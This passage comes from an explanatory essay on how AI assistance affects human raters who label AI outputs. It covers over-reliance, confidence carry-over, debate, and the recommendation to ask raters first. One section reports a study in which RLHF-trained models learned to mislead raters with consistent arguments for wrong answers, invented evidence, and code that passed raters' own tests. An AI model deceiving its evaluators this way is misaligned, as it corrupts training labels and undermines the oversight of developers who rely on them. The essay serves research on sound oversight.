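To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the version with quotations, this time with 264 people. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. Combining these majority votes with the AI's confident ratings gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, the best result in the study.

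Assistance probably doesn't account for all of the two-point rise from 89.3%. This round was open to everyone who had taken part before, which meant many raters had already practised. In a later round with the same pool, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set, compared with 75.1% at the start. Routing in that later round gave 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations.

Once raters had improved, the fullest form of help made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters. This is probably because the AI was still right on only about 60% of these sentences, so deferring to it lowered raters' accuracy more than it had before they improved. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters and then leaves it on for a year could therefore make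 experienced raters less accurate.

### Abstentions scored as errors

The study provides much less evidence about abstaining than its design would have allowed. Raters could skip a sentence or choose "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers instructed them to try to avoid both and scored "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

This scoring can make assistance look more useful than it is. Suppose unaided raters choose "Can't confidently assess" on 10% of sentences, and an assistant makes them feel able to answer all of these, though they are only guessing. Half of the guesses will be right, so measured accuracy rises by five points, even though the raters judge no better than before and the developer no longer learns that they couldn't judge these sentences. Quotations raised measured accuracy by six points. Much of that gain may well reflect better judgement, since the quotations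 contained relevant facts, but the accuracy figures do not separate better judgements from fewer abstentions.

Raters also reported their confidence in each rating on a four-point scale, but the researchers did not analyze these reports. The study therefore shows which kinds of assistance made people follow wrong verdicts, but not whether they had doubts when they did.

### Better scores, higher estimates

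Most evidence on how AI help affects people's view of their own performance comes from tasks other than rating AI outputs. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on every problem. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who did the same problems unaided averaged 9.5.

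Participants may have overestimated their own scores because they overestimated ChatGPT's. They thought it would have got 17.7 right by itself, when it averaged 13.7. People who mostly use a tool's answers and believe it is nearly always right will naturally believe they are nearly always right too. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately, so hiring raters who know a lot about AI may not help.

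Some of this overestimation would have occurred without AI. The participants thought they would have got 11.6 right unaided, about two more than the earlier group managed, and people usually overestimate themselves on hard tests. Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared in a statistical model of their data. In the raw averages, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by more than the highest-scoring group (4.5 problems compared with 1.7), though chance alone produces some of that difference.

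The comparison group in this experiment came from an earlier study. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a second experiment in which half of the participants used AI, the other half worked without it as the comparison group, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Koch reports that the second experiment had 452 participants and that those with AI again overestimated their scores substantially.

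The effect may not last once people stop using the assistant. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who had practised with an AI assistant underestimated their scores on the final test by an average of 0.5 points out of 6, and those who had practised without one by 0.9. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the chance that people had been more confident in the right one was about 70% in the AI group and 75% in the group without AI. Neither difference was statistically clear. But these people were judging answers they had worked out themselves, while raters with an assistant, like the participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study, have to judge a mixture of their own reasoning and the AI's.

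### Confidence that spreads from the AI

An AI system's stated confidence can change how sure people are of their own judgement. In Li and colleagues' *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), this shift lasted after the AI had stopped taking part, and it made most people's confidence a worse match for their accuracy. A rater who has worked with an assistant that sounds sure of everything may therefore skip too few items, even after the assistant is switched off.

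Long explanations can raise people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as in the experiment described earlier. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which reports that experiment, also tested matching the type of explanation to the model's confidence. People's confidence in the answers then came closer to the answers' real accuracy, and they became better at telling which were right. An AI's confidence can therefore help people judge its answers if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong and its explanations convey this.

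Li and Steyvers tested how useful those doubts are. They had 110 people watch coloured dots move down a screen and say which colour was most common. Each person answered and rated their confidence, then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could change their mind. The assistants were simulated, so the researchers could set their accuracy and sensitivity separately. The sensitivity figures are on the scale where Ana, whose confidence never varied, scored 0.5.

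| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The assistant in the last row was no more accurate than the people it advised, but it helped them as much as any other because they could tell when to ignore it. They came close to the best possible score of about 81%, which they would have reached by following the AI whenever it was right and relying on themselves otherwise. However, they saw the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, which raters usually don't, so they could learn how well the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy.

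Li and Steyvers's mathematical model also implies that a rater who can only guess does best by accepting the AI's answer every time, which makes their accuracy equal to the AI's. On a preference pair, the developer has then paid a person to give the AI's label. An assistant with better judgement would improve the label, but the rater would still contribute nothing to it, so the developer would be wrong to count it as a second opinion.

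### Experts near the edge of their field

Specialists also defer more when they know less about the exact question. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, most of them computer scientists with doctorates, to assess AI-written reports on scientific questions. In the "near-expert" condition, the experts picked questions from an existing set, prioritizing those within their expertise. In the "deep-expert" condition, they wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately. Their tasks included flagging irrelevant passages, which an AI judge had also done.

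The researchers then took 20 reports on which the experts and the AI had disagreed most and asked the experts to reconsider 151 disagreements, showing them the AI's reasoning where it was available. Experts could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time in both conditions. When they did not keep it, near-experts were significantly more likely to adopt the AI's answer, and deep experts more likely to call the difference subjective.

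The experiment has no answer key, so a near-expert who switched may have been right to do so. The deep experts had also written the questions, which gave them special authority on what was relevant, apart from their expertise. With so few experts, one or two unusually stubborn or agreeable people could account for much of the difference between the groups. Still, one would expect this pattern if people defer to an AI more when they know less. That matters for escalation, because a developer who sends a cardiology item to a dermatologist along with the AI's verdict may get back a doctor's endorsement of that verdict rather than an independent judgment.

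In another part of the project, 15 researchers checked whether citations supported the claims attached to them. They could skip material beyond their expertise, but were instructed to avoid skipping where possible so that the results would not lean towards simple cases. That concern is reasonable when measuring average quality, but it meant that this study, like DeepMind's, discouraged raters from showing where they lacked the knowledge to judge.

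### Answers that training has made convincing

So far the assistant's mistakes have been accidental, but training on human approval can also produce wrong answers that raters are unusually likely to accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this by having people judge small language models' answers before and after such training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, while the model argued for one of them. In the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

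| Task and training signal | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely better at the tasks, but raters approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than chance. Raters put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more believable evidence. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own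 tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but raters could easily see that it was wrong.

An option to abstain would probably have caught few of these errors. On the reading task, raters accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the training. But their confidence is hard to interpret, because Wen and colleagues deliberately designed the pay to discourage answers of 50%. For programs, a rater earned $9 for being right with full confidence, $1 for being wrong with full confidence, and $2 for being unsure. A rater with no idea could therefore expect to earn more by claiming certainty ($5 on average) than by admitting ignorance. The researchers warn that the confidence figures are not true probabilities.

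The models had about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date. But human checking was still weak in 2026, when the programmers Kaufman and Murali tested recognised only about half of the incorrect AI-written assertions. Wen and colleagues also called for tests of whether AI assistance helps people with misleading errors. DeepMind's results are a partial answer. When the AI showed raters quotations without its reasoning or verdict, the quotations neither measurably harmed nor clearly helped raters on sentences the AI had misjudged. However, nobody had trained that AI to win raters' approval for false sentences, and one that had learned to do so might choose misleading quotations.

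### Debate and the judge's confidence

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The method could suit raters who would otherwise trust a single confident argument, because good arguments on both sides give them a reason to feel unsure. DeepMind's study included a simple version, in which raters saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

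These raters did not follow wrong verdicts more than unaided raters did, but they didn't benefit from right ones either. They were right 64.9% of the time on the difficult sentences, slightly below the 67.3% of unaided raters and clearly below the 73.3% of raters who saw only search results and quotations. Jain and colleagues note that the AI had no training in arguing both sides, and that the text was twice as long as in any other version, so some people may have ignored it. They also reviewed earlier debate experiments and found that judges benefited when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as access to a passage, and otherwise gained little.

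Besides improving accuracy, debate could help a developer who allows abstention by making raters unsure about the items they are more likely to misjudge. Suppose a rater's accuracy on 100 items stays at 65% after debate, but the rater becomes unsure about 40 of them and gets 20 of those right. The developer can escalate those 40, and the rater is right on 45 of the other 60, or 75%. Assistance that produced the same overall accuracy but left the rater sure of every answer would be much less useful. The debate judges in the DeepMind study rated their confidence, and those ratings could have been used to test whether debate has this effect. Analysing them would cost far less than running a new experiment.

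### Asking the rater first

Most of these problems are easier to manage if the form asks for the rater's own judgement and confidence before showing any AI assistance. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. Asking first also shows the developer what the rater could do alone. In the painkiller example, where A has the right dose, the form could ask for a judgement at the start, again after showing quotations from a reference book, and a third time if it then shows the AI's verdict.

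| At the start | After the quotations | After the AI's verdict | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 90% sure | A | A | An independent human rating |
| Cannot judge | A | A | A rating that rests on the quoted source |
| Cannot judge | Cannot judge | A | The AI's label, so the item still needs a specialist |
| A, 90% sure | A | B | A conflict for someone else to settle |

With only the final answers, the first three rows would look identical, and the developer can't reconstruct the difference later by asking the raters. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people produced ideas and short texts, some alone and some with a chatbot. A week later they often misremembered which were their own, especially when they had used the chatbot for only one of the two steps, and they overestimated how well they remembered.

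Asking raters for their own judgement first does not fully protect it, because confidence picked up from the AI on earlier items can carry over. A developer should therefore keep some raters, or some whole days, free of AI assistance for comparison. The developer can also measure over-reliance by including gold items on which the AI's verdict is known to be wrong, showing the verdict to half of the raters, and comparing the two halves. To detect a drop as large as that from 61.5% to 45%, it would need about 140 ratings from each half, and more if a few people supplied most of them. It should repeat the test every few months, since in DeepMind's study the quotations stopped helping once raters had practised, and the fullest form of help made them less accurate.

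Every form of assistance in that study made raters slower, and a rater with 15 minutes per task doesn't have time for the full sequence, which involves judging every item three times. It makes more sense to ask for the initial judgement on every item and show the quotations only when the rater is unsure or the AI's rating differs from theirs. When the rater and the AI are both confident and agree, more reading is unlikely to change the label, and only gold items will show whether both are wrong.
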